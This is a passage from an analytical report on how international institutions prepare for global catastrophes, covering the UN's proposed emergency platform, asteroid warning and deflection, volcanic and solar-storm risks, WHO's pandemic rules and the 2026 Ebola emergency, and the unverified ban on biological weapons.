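Guterres replied that his platform would use existing mechanisms and "would not displace them in any way". One of his four factors for starting a platform was whether an existing mechanism could cope, so in principle one would start only where it added something. It has a gap to fill because the humanitarian officials who organise food aid do not run banks, shipping routes or computer networks and have no authority over them.

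The brief partly undermines this reply elsewhere. Participating agencies and international lenders would "cooperate with and report to the Secretary-General" while remaining fully accountable to their own governing bodies. They would also have to lend staff during a crisis, when they most needed those staff themselves. An agency could then face two sets of requests, with no rule for deciding between them. Concern about this extra layer probably explains why so much of Action 54(a) protects the roles of existing bodies.

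Other critics thought the new power was unnecessary because the Secretary-General could already do everything in the plan, and the brief contains good evidence for their view. In April 2022, during the cost-of-living crisis, Guterres set up a Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance without needing a standing authority. He recruited six heads of state and government as its champions, put his deputy in charge of a steering group, and brought in companies and researchers. The General Assembly welcomed the group the following month.

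A standing arrangement could still have saved time. Guterres wanted a list of available experts, and agreements with the agencies that employed them, ready before a crisis began. Without these, each Secretary-General has to improvise. But the UN could prepare both without a new power, as long as the agencies are willing. This weakens the case for the authority Guterres sought, and it means governments left him free to carry out some of the most practical parts of his plan.

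**Selective use.** Hoffman reports that critics from developing countries feared a crisis would count as global only when it hurt rich countries. They pointed to debt, which severely damages poor countries without disrupting life in rich ones. The brief's definition refers to a significant proportion of the world's population, most of which lives in developing countries, and its list includes disruptions to finance, so the definition does not support this fear. The risk of selective use comes from the discretion the brief gives the Secretary-General, who might find it easier to convene a platform when the UN's largest donors wanted one.

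The plan did not include a fund. Hoffman notes that donors routinely leave more than a third of the UN's humanitarian needs unmet. Better-organised meetings alone would not fill that gap. The platform would also act only after a shock had happened. Guterres accepted this and wrote that the best protection for vulnerable people was to carry out existing agreements on disasters, climate and development. The Quaker UN Office (2023) supported the platform but complained that the brief did not cover how the response to a shock should also help to build peace.

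### What the UN did next

The Secretary-General's office took charge of Action 54(a) and set deadlines for two tasks. By 30 April 2025 it was to set up an internal task team to explore ways of improving the response to complex global shocks. By 30 June it was to prepare a short "elements paper" that listed existing mechanisms, defined the main concepts and included a plan for involving member states. The United Nations lists both tasks as completed. The task team is an office working group, unlike the team of borrowed experts that would have run a platform during a crisis.

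Listing the existing mechanisms is a sensible first step because the dispute over duplication was partly about facts. Governments would have a specific gap to discuss if the list showed that no one is responsible for responding to, say, a long worldwide loss of digital connectivity. If existing bodies already cover most of the brief's seven shocks, the case for a new mechanism is weaker.

The UN was next due to consult member states in the last quarter of 2025. In January 2026 its page still stated that these consultations "will take place", but the page may simply have been out of date. Its milestones did not include the internal procedures that the UN had promised in its first Global Risk Report. It remains unconfirmed whether the consultations took place or whether the procedures existed by December 2026.

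If the UN does write the procedures, they could cover more than "within existing authorities" might suggest. They could name the official who has to start an assessment, set a time limit for consultations, and include the list of experts and the agreements with agencies. The UN could test them in exercises with a simulated cyberattack or pandemic. They could also state when a crisis group has to close, which the 2023 brief did not.

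Internal procedures could not oblige the World Bank or the World Health Organization to report to the Secretary-General, and agencies short of money may be reluctant to promise staff. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and the next Secretary-General could easily rewrite or drop procedures that exist only inside the UN's offices.

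## How do institutions deal with asteroids, giant eruptions and solar storms?

Asteroids have the clearest international procedure of the three hazards. Astronomers and space agencies have agreed in advance when to warn of a possible impact and when to start planning a mission, and NASA has shown that a spacecraft can change an asteroid's orbit. Nobody can prevent a giant eruption or a solar storm, so protection against them depends on warning and relief. Forecasters already warn airlines and power companies about solar storms, but no international body is responsible for dealing with the damage a giant eruption would do to the world's harvests.

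### Finding asteroids and raising the alarm

An asteroid more than a kilometre wide could cool the whole planet. Rhodes and Kemp add that one between 140 metres and a kilometre wide could indirectly cause a global catastrophe. Lin (2026), in *China is building early warning system to spot Earth-smashing asteroids*, reports that scientists believe they have found the vast majority of the kilometre-wide objects but not most of those under 140 metres. Xinhua's *China to build space-ground monitoring network for asteroid defense* (2026) puts the number of catalogued near-Earth asteroids at more than 40,000. Astronomers know of none that will definitely hit Earth in the foreseeable future.

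Telescopes on the ground cannot see asteroids that approach from the direction of the Sun. China plans a group of satellites to watch that part of the sky. As of early 2025, NASA expected to launch NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids, in autumn 2027.

Two groups do most of the international work on asteroids, and both grew out of recommendations that a UN committee on outer space endorsed in 2013. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, links observatories and individual astronomers. They send their measurements to a central clearing house, and three centres independently calculate the chance of an impact. The European Space Agency (ESA) chairs the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which consists of 20 space agencies. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs is SMPAG's secretariat and passes IAWN's warnings on to governments.

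The two groups have agreed on thresholds for action. UN-SPIDER, a UN programme on the use of space technology in disasters, lists the thresholds for warnings and for preparations on the ground, and the Global Challenges Foundation describes the threshold for missions.

| Step | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 m | Any |
| Threatened countries begin preparations on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Under 20 years |
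| SMPAG starts planning a space mission | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Under 50 years |

The thresholds treat probability and size separately, so they do not reflect expected loss. A 12-metre object with a 2 per cent chance of impact would trigger a formal warning, while a kilometre-wide one with a 0.9 per cent chance would not, although it could do far more harm. Astronomers publish the odds for both kinds of object, so the larger one would be noticed, but nobody would have a formal duty to start planning for it.

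### The case of 2024 YR4

The procedure had its first real use in January 2025. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a survey telescope in Chile photographed the asteroid on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed closest to Earth. Observers in Arizona, Japan and Australia observed it again within 12 hours. Right after the discovery became public, the three centres identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032.

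| Date | Chance of hitting Earth in 2032 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% | IAWN sends its warning |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | The estimate peaks |
| 21 February 2025 | Below 1% | The estimate falls under the warning threshold |
| 23 February 2025 | 0.004% | IAWN gives the all-clear the next day |
| February 2026 | None | New observations rule out any impact on Earth for 100 years |

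IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) went to the chair of SMPAG and to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs. It put the asteroid's width at 40 to 90 metres and warned that an impact could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. The possible impact sites lay along a corridor from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa and the Arabian Sea to South Asia. The UN office then informed every member state for the first time, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025).

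SMPAG was already running an exercise about an imaginary asteroid, and its members had been meeting weekly for it since August. They discussed the real asteroid in Vienna on 5 and 6 February. Its estimated size range extended above and below their 50-metre threshold, and SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that they concluded it was too early for immediate action.

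The estimate rose because astronomers had measured the asteroid's path more precisely, not because the asteroid had changed course. Suppose astronomers know only that it will cross a line a million kilometres long, with Earth somewhere on it and every crossing point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is 1.3 per cent. Better measurements then shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 per cent. If the next improvement shows that Earth is off the line, the chance drops to almost nothing. IAWN had said in its warning that the figure could climb to "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely fall back below 1 per cent.

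The measurements that settled the matter were hard to get because a full moon stopped observations for about a week in February, and after that only large telescopes could detect the asteroid. Micheli and colleagues credit IAWN with keeping observers informed of each other's plans, which helped them avoid wasting scarce telescope time or relying on a single station. IAWN sent its *Final Notification* (2025) 26 days after the warning, to the same two recipients.

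Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had about a 4 per cent chance of hitting the Moon, which could have endangered satellites around Earth. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, astronomers widely assumed that they could not observe it again until 2028, but a team found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might detect it. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) used the telescope's observations to calculate that the asteroid would pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, and also ruled out an impact on Earth over the next century.

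Identification worked well, but the timing was fortunate. Had the chance of impact still been 3 per cent when the asteroid faded from view in spring 2025, governments might have had to wait until June 2028 for better data, leaving four and a half years to build and launch a spacecraft and reach the asteroid. De Wit and colleagues expect this problem to become more common, because new surveys will find many small objects that fade before astronomers can work out their orbits. The case is also limited evidence about global catastrophes, since an asteroid of this size could destroy a city but not harm the whole world.

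### Can anyone deflect an asteroid?

NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) provided the evidence that people can reduce the risk from asteroids. On 26 September 2022 a spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 151 metres wide that circles a larger one, Didymos. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 32 minutes, or 4.5 per cent.

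ESA's Hera spacecraft has since reached the pair to inspect the damage. Greenwood's *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission* reports that the impact flattened one face of Dimorphos and left a crater across the whole width of that side. Scientists had disagreed about whether to expect a crater, a change of shape or neither. The answer matters for planning because debris flying off an asteroid gives it an extra push, whose size depends on what the asteroid is made of.

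DART changed the orbit of one small asteroid, Dimorphos, by crashing a spacecraft into it. An asteroid a kilometre wide has about 290 times the volume of Dimorphos, so if it were equally dense, the same spacecraft would change its speed by only about 1/290 as much. Mission planners would need a heavier spacecraft, several spacecraft, or more time. A change of one centimetre per second moves an asteroid about 3,150 kilometres over ten years, roughly half the Earth's radius, and orbital motion usually adds to that shift. Large asteroids are the easiest to find early, so they are likely to come with the longest warning.

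### Who would decide?

SMPAG can recommend a mission but cannot order one. *Information by the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2021) sets out its legal working group's views on who could. The group's members gave their own opinions, not those of governments, and called several points tentative.

In their view, the Security Council has the strongest powers. It could treat an asteroid as a threat to peace and authorise a mission, or require states to carry one out, even if the mission would otherwise break a treaty. If a permanent member vetoed this, the General Assembly could recommend a mission but could not override existing law. A state has a right and a duty to try to protect its own people as far as its resources allow, but international law does not require it to help another state in any particular way. A country without a space programme would therefore depend on others' goodwill.

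Nuclear explosives might be the only way to move a large asteroid at short notice. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty bans its parties from setting off nuclear explosions in space for any purpose. The lawyers thought a state might be excused if nothing else could prevent a catastrophe, but wanted governments to use this argument "only with utmost care". In October 2025 the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) was still collecting existing studies of the nuclear option.

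A failed deflection might move an asteroid's impact from one country to another. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, the state that launched the spacecraft would probably have to pay for damage on the ground, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. That rule protects bystanders, but it could also make a capable state hesitate to act. The working group suggested discussing liability before a mission is needed. Disputes would probably be worst over asteroids the size of 2024 YR4, which threaten only some countries. If the asteroid were a kilometre wide, every government would have a reason to want the mission to succeed.

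In October 2025 the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) still had only a draft plan for responding to a credible asteroid threat, though its members were practising their response. Preparations for an actual impact are weaker still. Rhodes and Kemp found that the asteroid bodies do little to prepare for one and leave most of that work to general disaster relief.

### Eruptions that cool the climate

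A large explosive eruption can inject sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms droplets that reflect sunlight for a year or more. Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, erupted in this way in 1815. The following summer, New England had frost, crops failed in western Europe and the Chinese province of Yunnan suffered famine.

Researchers estimate from sulphur in polar ice that one or two eruptions of this size occur every thousand years, which implies a chance of roughly 10 to 18 per cent over a century. Super-eruptions, which eject at least ten times as much material, are far rarer. The rate Rhodes and Kemp give implies a chance of about 0.6 per cent over a century. Estimates of how much a super-eruption would cool the planet range from less than 2 degrees Celsius to about 8, partly because nobody knows how large the droplets would grow. Larger droplets reflect less sunlight and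 fall out of the air sooner.

National observatories monitor individual volcanoes and warn people nearby, but many volcanoes have few or no instruments, especially in poorer countries. For aviation, nine advisory centres around the world track airborne volcanic ash that could affect flight routes, under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). No observatory or advisory centre is responsible for planning for the bad harvests an eruption could cause on another continent.

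That task would fall to several organisations. The World Meteorological Organization could help forecast the cooling, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization could estimate the crop losses, and the World Food Programme could deliver aid if donors paid for it. The Agricultural Market Information System, which the G20 set up in 2011 after a surge in food prices, comes closest to being a body for sudden food shortages. It tracks supplies of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, and its members can meet quickly in a crisis. However, it cannot release grain or stop a government from banning exports.

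World cereal stocks have recently equalled about 30 per cent of a year's use, or between three and four months' supply. Much of that grain is in China, and governments might keep their stocks for their own people. After Tambora, the shortage lasted through one poor growing season in most places, so existing stocks and trade might prevent mass starvation after a similar eruption today if countries shared their grain. Several failed harvests in a row would be much harder to survive. An effective plan would settle in advance how countries share grain and which crops farmers switch to.

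### Solar storms

The Sun sometimes throws out a cloud of magnetised gas, which can reach Earth in less than a day. A powerful one disturbs Earth's magnetic field and drives electric currents through long power lines. In March 1989 one of these solar storms cut off electricity to about six million people in Quebec for nine hours. A storm in 1859 was considerably stronger, but the telegraph was the only large electrical network it could disrupt. Published estimates of the chance of another storm on that scale within a decade range from under 2 per cent to about 12 per cent.

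Forecasters can usually see the cloud leave the Sun, but they cannot tell how much harm it will do until they know the direction of its magnetic field. Spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth measure this as the cloud passes them, so the final warning comes only about 15 to 60 minutes before the storm. That is enough time to change how a power grid operates but not to repair or replace equipment.

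Aviation has the most developed international arrangements. Since 2019, ICAO-designated centres have issued worldwide advisories on radio communication, satellite navigation and radiation at flying altitude. Airlines can then avoid routes near the poles or fly lower.

**Power grids** prepare for solar storms under national rules. In the United States, regulators require grid operators to have procedures for these storms and to check whether their large transformers could withstand a severe one. Other countries have weaker rules or none. An operator that receives a warning can postpone maintenance and reduce the load on vulnerable lines. A long blackout would be most likely if many large transformers failed together, because replacing one can take more than a year.

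**Satellite operators** receive space weather forecasts from national weather agencies and can delay launches or switch off sensitive equipment, but this does not always prevent losses. In February 2022 SpaceX lost up to 40 newly launched satellites after a minor storm made the upper atmosphere denser and increased drag on them. Voluntary UN guidelines from 2019 encourage states to share space weather data and forecasts.

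Solar storms have better warning arrangements than giant eruptions, and most of the measures against them are ordinary engineering. Stronger transformers and a stock of spares would make a catastrophe less likely, but no international body checks whether countries have either.

### The Sendai Framework

Governments adopted the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction at a UN conference in Japan in 2015. The framework is non-binding, runs until 2030 and sets seven global targets, including fewer deaths, smaller economic losses and wider access to early warnings. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) helps countries carry it out and collects their reports. UNDRR is mainly an advisory office, and other parts of the UN organise relief.

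On paper, the framework covers all three hazards, since it applies to disasters of any size or frequency. In 2020 UNDRR and the International Science Council, a body that represents scientific organisations, published a list of 302 hazards that includes asteroid impacts, volcanic hazards and geomagnetic storms. But the list does not assign responsibility for any hazard, and it does not distinguish an eruption that buries a village from one that ruins harvests worldwide.

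The reporting system is less suited to global catastrophes. Countries report mainly on past losses. The target for deaths, for example, compares the average rate for 2020 to 2030 with the rate for 2005 to 2015. A hazard that kills almost nobody in either period has almost no effect on the result, however many people it might kill later. Building flood defences could therefore improve a country's result, but strengthening its power grid against a once-in-a-century solar storm probably would not.

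Reporting by country can also miss risks that begin abroad, because a national risk assessment usually starts with dangers on the country's own territory. A country without volcanoes may leave out eruptions even if it imports most of its food. UNDRR could address part of this problem without a new treaty by asking governments how they would cope with losing imports or electricity for several months, whatever the cause. Governments would still have to agree to answer, and the results would be estimates rather than records of actual losses.

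### Why did asteroids score so badly?

Respondents to the UN's 2024 survey rated institutions least prepared for space-based events, a category that combined asteroids with solar storms. A respondent thinking of a long blackout caused by a solar storm could reasonably have given a low score that would understate how well institutions search for asteroids. The survey also closed eight months before IAWN's first warning reached governments, so few respondents had reason to know that the warning procedure existed.

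Even a well-informed respondent might have hesitated to give asteroids a high score, because the institutions that deal with them are strong on identification, promising on reduction and weak on mitigation. Success in finding asteroids is also easy to overlook, since it mostly leads to announcements that no impact is expected.

The close pass of the asteroid Apophis in April 2029 may help show how much of the low score was due to unfamiliarity. Apophis is about 375 metres wide and will pass safely inside the orbits of some satellites. In 2004, astronomers briefly estimated its chance of impact at nearly 3 per cent. The UN has declared 2029 the International Year of Asteroid Awareness and Planetary Defence. If a later survey listed asteroids separately and their score rose after that year without any change in the procedure, that would suggest the earlier score reflected low publicity more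 than poor preparedness.

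## How do institutions deal with pandemics and biological weapons?

Almost every country must report dangerous outbreaks under binding international rules, and the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international emergency within days of learning of an outbreak. The arrangements for sharing vaccines and treatments are much less complete, because a 2025 agreement on pandemics cannot take effect until governments finish its annex. Biological weapons are illegal under a treaty with nearly 190 members, but no international body checks whether members obey it.

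### How a pandemic alarm works

The International Health Regulations are a treaty meant to stop diseases from spreading between countries. WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) includes the latest amendments, which came into force in September 2025.

A national government normally raises the alarm first. When doctors or laboratories report something worrying, health officials have 48 hours to assess it. They ask whether the event could seriously harm public health, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification.

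Governments sometimes prefer to keep quiet about an outbreak, so WHO can also act on news reports or information from other states. It then asks the government concerned to confirm the information, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. WHO cannot send investigators into a country without that country's permission.

WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". The term means an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. He consults the affected country and a committee of outside experts, but neither can overrule him.

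Until 2025 this was the only formal level of alarm. WHO declared such an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, yet many governments did little until 11 March, when the Director-General called the outbreak a pandemic. The Regulations gave that word no legal meaning. The amendments created a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", which MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) describes as WHO's new highest alert. An infectious disease qualifies if it meets all of these conditions:

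- it has spread widely in several countries
- it is overwhelming their health systems
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption
- it requires rapid international action that involves all parts of government and society

A high risk of the first three is enough, so WHO need not wait until hospitals are full.

### What a declaration requires of states

A declaration lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers. They lapse after three months unless he extends them, and states may ignore them. Two of the amendments in PAHO's *Proposed amendments in accordance with decision WHA75(9)* (2023) would have deleted the word "non-binding" from the definition of these recommendations, but governments kept it. Even in a pandemic emergency, WHO cannot close a border, order a lockdown or make anyone accept a vaccine.

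Most of the binding duties apply all the time. States must be able to detect outbreaks, report them and answer WHO's questions. A state that seriously disrupts international travel or trade on health grounds must explain its reasons to WHO within 48 hours. WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot punish it. The amendments added a duty to help other countries respond, limited by each state's laws and resources.

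*Global Health Law Reforms* (Burci, Strobeyko and Morich, 2024) lists the main failures early in the COVID-19 pandemic as poor compliance with the duty to share information, excessive restrictions on travel and trade, and the hoarding of health products. The first two are connected, because a government that expects to lose trade and tourists has a reason to delay reporting an outbreak. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted flights from southern Africa within days. The amendments did little to change the incentive to delay. A stronger rule against travel bans might help, but governments are unlikely to give up control of their borders during an epidemic.

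### The Ebola alarm of 2026

WHO used the procedure for an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus consulted both governments and declared an emergency on 17 May 2026. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives his reasons. The Congolese province of Ituri had eight confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones, and the true number was probably much higher. Two travellers had carried the disease to Uganda's capital, Kampala, and there was no approved vaccine or treatment for this type of Ebola. Tedros decided that the epidemic did not qualify as a pandemic emergency.

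He acted before the expert committee had met, which was a first in WHO's history (Anderson, *WHO*, 2026). The committee met two days later and agreed with him. On 22 May, WHO published the temporary recommendations in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

The declaration was quick, but the outbreak was detected late. WHO staff thought it had begun a couple of months earlier. Anderson's report gives several explanations: health workers were fleeing a war, the early symptoms resembled malaria, and the usual test was designed for a different type of Ebola. The country's only laboratory that could test for this type was 1,700 kilometres from the outbreak. A faster committee would not have solved any of these problems. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, complained that WHO had been late, and Tedros replied that WHO supports national health services but does not replace them.

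WHO could not enforce its advice either. It had told all countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, but by 20 May the United States was refusing entry to citizens of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda and Sudan.

Six months after the declaration, the epidemic was still out of control. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 17 November. Of the 720 people who died in the previous three weeks, 452 died outside treatment centres, a sign that health workers were still finding many patients too late. WHO called insecurity the greatest obstacle. International spread was more limited. Kenya and Nigeria had also confirmed cases, but they had no new ones and had begun the 42-day wait before they could declare their outbreaks over.

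### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it will bind only the states that ratify it. None has done so, because governments decided not to open it for signature until they had adopted an annex on sharing pathogens. The agreement will come into force 30 days after the sixtieth ratification.

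In the agreement, governments promise to improve surveillance, reduce the spread of diseases from animals to people, and expand production of vaccines and medicines to more parts of the world. Phrases such as "as appropriate" weaken many of these promises. The text also states that WHO has no power to impose lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination.

Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and in return participating manufacturers would share the vaccines, tests and treatments developed from them. Under the main agreement, each of these manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of its production available to WHO during a pandemic emergency. It would donate at least half of that share, and WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices.

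Negotiations on the annex began in July 2025 and missed their first deadline, the World Health Assembly of May 2026. The next month, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) appealed to heads of government to help finish it. In a declaration on pandemics that autumn, the UN General Assembly also called for the annex to be completed. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), issued after a two-week meeting in November, gave May 2027 as the new target.

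The main dispute is about what companies must promise before they receive samples and data. Nearly every regional group that spoke at the opening of the talks in September raised contracts, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). Developing countries want these contracts to be binding. Rich countries bought up most of the early COVID-19 vaccines, and developing countries do not want to depend on charity again.

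In *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026), Cullinan describes a plan from the African countries under which each country or region would keep its own samples and data. A manufacturer that wanted them would sign one contract with the country or region about access and another with WHO about sharing the benefits.

Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that controlling access to pathogen samples and data would give countries much power over companies. A manufacturer may be able to get the same pathogen elsewhere, and it would be hard to prove which sample or data a vaccine came from. Restrictions could also slow vaccine research. He would instead impose the duty to share when a company asks a government to approve or buy its product, because companies cannot avoid that step.

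This would be easier to enforce, but it would move the power to a different group of governments. The largest markets for new vaccines are mostly in rich countries, so developing countries would have to trust the governments there to impose the duty on companies during a pandemic. Pakistan's delegate also rejected the argument that access controls are pointless, telling the November meeting that finding a pathogen's genetic sequence somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it.

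Several basic definitions are also unsettled. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports that the September meeting ended without consensus on which pathogens to cover, which laboratories and databases would take part, or who an advisory group would report to. But delegates thought their positions were getting closer.

Even if governments meet the new target, the Pandemic Agreement is unlikely to be in force before 2028. It needs 60 ratifications, as did the 2023 treaty on the high seas, which took more than two years to get them.

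### WHO without the United States

The United States, which had been WHO's largest donor, left the organization in January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice, and stopped funding it. In May 2025 the other members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the $5.3 billion that WHO had first proposed. They also agreed to raise their compulsory contributions by 20 per cent, which makes WHO somewhat less dependent on voluntary ones.

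The US government had also rejected the amendments to the Regulations in July 2025. It had begun the revision itself, as Burci (2026) notes in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*. Its absence from the agreement matters particularly for the annex, because many of the companies that could make vaccines in a pandemic are American. These companies could still sign contracts with WHO voluntarily, but the US government would have no duty under the agreement to let the doses leave the country.

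Tedros declined to blame American funding cuts for the late discovery of the Ebola outbreak, saying it would be hard to link the delay to money alone. The wrong test was used, and it would have missed the virus in a well-funded clinic too. But a smaller WHO has fewer staff to send when several emergencies happen at once.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types or in amounts that have no peaceful justification. They also may not make weapons to deliver these agents or toxins, or help anyone else get them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of biological weapons in war, and Rhodes and Kemp note that it now applies to all states as customary law.

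The Biological Weapons Convention bans activities according to their purpose, because the same microbes and equipment can be used to make vaccines or weapons. The ban therefore covers technologies that nobody had thought of when it took effect in 1975. But violations are hard to prove, because inspectors can't just count fermenters as they would count missiles, and would have to judge what a laboratory's staff intend to do with them.

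The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. During the Cold War the Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory, and Western governments doubted that inspections would work. After joining, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia admitted only in 1992. Governments later spent six years negotiating an inspection protocol. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

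The American objection was partly right, since a weapons programme can fit into a small building and needs no large stockpile. Inspections could still make cheating riskier and more expensive, and they would give states a recognised way to prove their innocence. At present members are supposed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, but many do not submit one, and nobody checks the rest.

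The Biological Weapons Convention does not have its own organisation. Rhodes and Kemp, using 2019 figures, compare its three-person support unit with the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban, which had around 500 staff and a yearly budget of about €70 million. The convention's members added a fourth post to the unit in 2022.

In the same year they created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group's work covers verification, scientific advice, help for countries that are attacked, and cooperation on peaceful research. At the end of 2024 it nearly agreed on new bodies for science and cooperation, but it did not reach the consensus it needed. Some governments want a single binding treaty that includes verification, while others would rather start with the parts that are nearly ready.

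The group was meeting again in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and Blick's *L'IA facilite le développement des armes biologiques, avertit l'ONU* (2026) reported that negotiations were continuing. António Guterres told delegates that the convention still had no permanent body to review science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). After four years, the group had thus achieved none of its main goals. Guterres also warned that AI and advances in biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to develop.

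Khotcholava argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, that new measures must cover threats to farming and equipment as well as human disease. A system designed only around human disease could miss an attack on crops, which the convention also bans.

Governments rely mainly on national law to keep biological weapons from individuals and terrorist groups. In 2004 the Security Council ordered all states to prevent such groups from obtaining biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The order binds even states that haven't joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but each government enforces it at home.

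### Investigating an alleged attack

A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. Russia did this in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while three members voted against and ten abstained. The case suggests that the procedure would be of little use against a permanent member, or in any dispute that already divides the permanent members.

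The Secretary-General has a separate power to investigate suspected uses of chemical or biological weapons. Under the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which the General Assembly set up in 1987 and the Security Council endorsed in 1988, any UN member can report a suspected use. The Secretary-General can then send a team without asking the Council. He has no permanent inspectors, so he draws the team from experts nominated by governments and sends samples to laboratories they have also nominated.

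The mechanism covers only alleged use, so it cannot examine a suspected factory or stockpile. Its investigators also need a country's permission to enter. UN investigators confirmed the use of chemical weapons in Syria in 2013, but their mandate did not allow them to say who was responsible. No Secretary-General has used the mechanism to investigate a biological attack. Such a case would probably be harder, because an outbreak could spread for weeks before anyone suspected it was deliberate.

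In October 2026, Russia and 17 other countries asked Guterres to review the mechanism, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism*, 2026). Some of the procedures date from 1989, so there is a reasonable case for updating them. But a review that required every government's consent could weaken the mechanism's main advantage, which is the Secretary-General's freedom to act without the Council.

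There is also a gap between the institutions that deal with health and those that deal with weapons. No international body has the power to find out whether an outbreak of unknown origin began naturally, in a laboratory accident or in an attack. WHO's advisory group on the origins of new diseases reported in 2025 that it still could not rule out a laboratory accident as the source of COVID-19. China had not provided much of the information the group had requested.

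### What happened to the Advisory Board's proposals?

The High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism had four main ideas on biological risk in 2023. Governments have not fully adopted any of them.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, a group of senior figures, reviewed the handling of COVID-19. *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk Vulnerabilities*, the panel's response to the UN survey published in July 2025, still asked for "a threats council or an emergency platform". A council of heads of state could have pressed leaders to settle the annex, though the same dispute might have recurred among more senior people.

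**Independent monitoring.** The amended Regulations created a committee to help carry them out, but its members represent states. Outside experts can review a country's preparedness if its government invites them. In 2018, before the Advisory Board existed, WHO and the World Bank set up an independent monitoring board. It reported on the world's general readiness but did not check whether each country had kept its promises.

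**Common biorisk standards** have made more progress. WHO publishes guidance on laboratory safety and security, and in 2024 its members adopted a resolution urging states to strengthen their rules. Because both are voluntary, laboratories that handle dangerous material may face strict inspections in one country and almost none in another, although an accident in either could start a pandemic.

**Scientific advice on biological weapons** is among the subjects on which the convention's working group has failed to agree.

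### Preparedness and the fall in concern

The two systems are strong and weak at different tasks.

| Task | Pandemics | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Fairly good once a laboratory recognises the disease; poor where local health services are weak | Poor; no inspections, and investigations only after alleged use |
| Reduction | Limited; voluntary laboratory standards and promises in an agreement not yet in force | A clear and nearly universal ban, but no way to check compliance |
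| Mitigation | WHO can coordinate relief; no binding system for sharing vaccines | Mostly the same health services, with no agreed procedure for requesting help under the convention |

Mitigation matters most in the worst outbreaks, but the world has not tested it against a disease that spreads as easily as COVID-19 and is much deadlier. In such an outbreak, vaccines would help only if factories, transport and hospitals kept working, which nothing in the Pandemic Agreement can guarantee.

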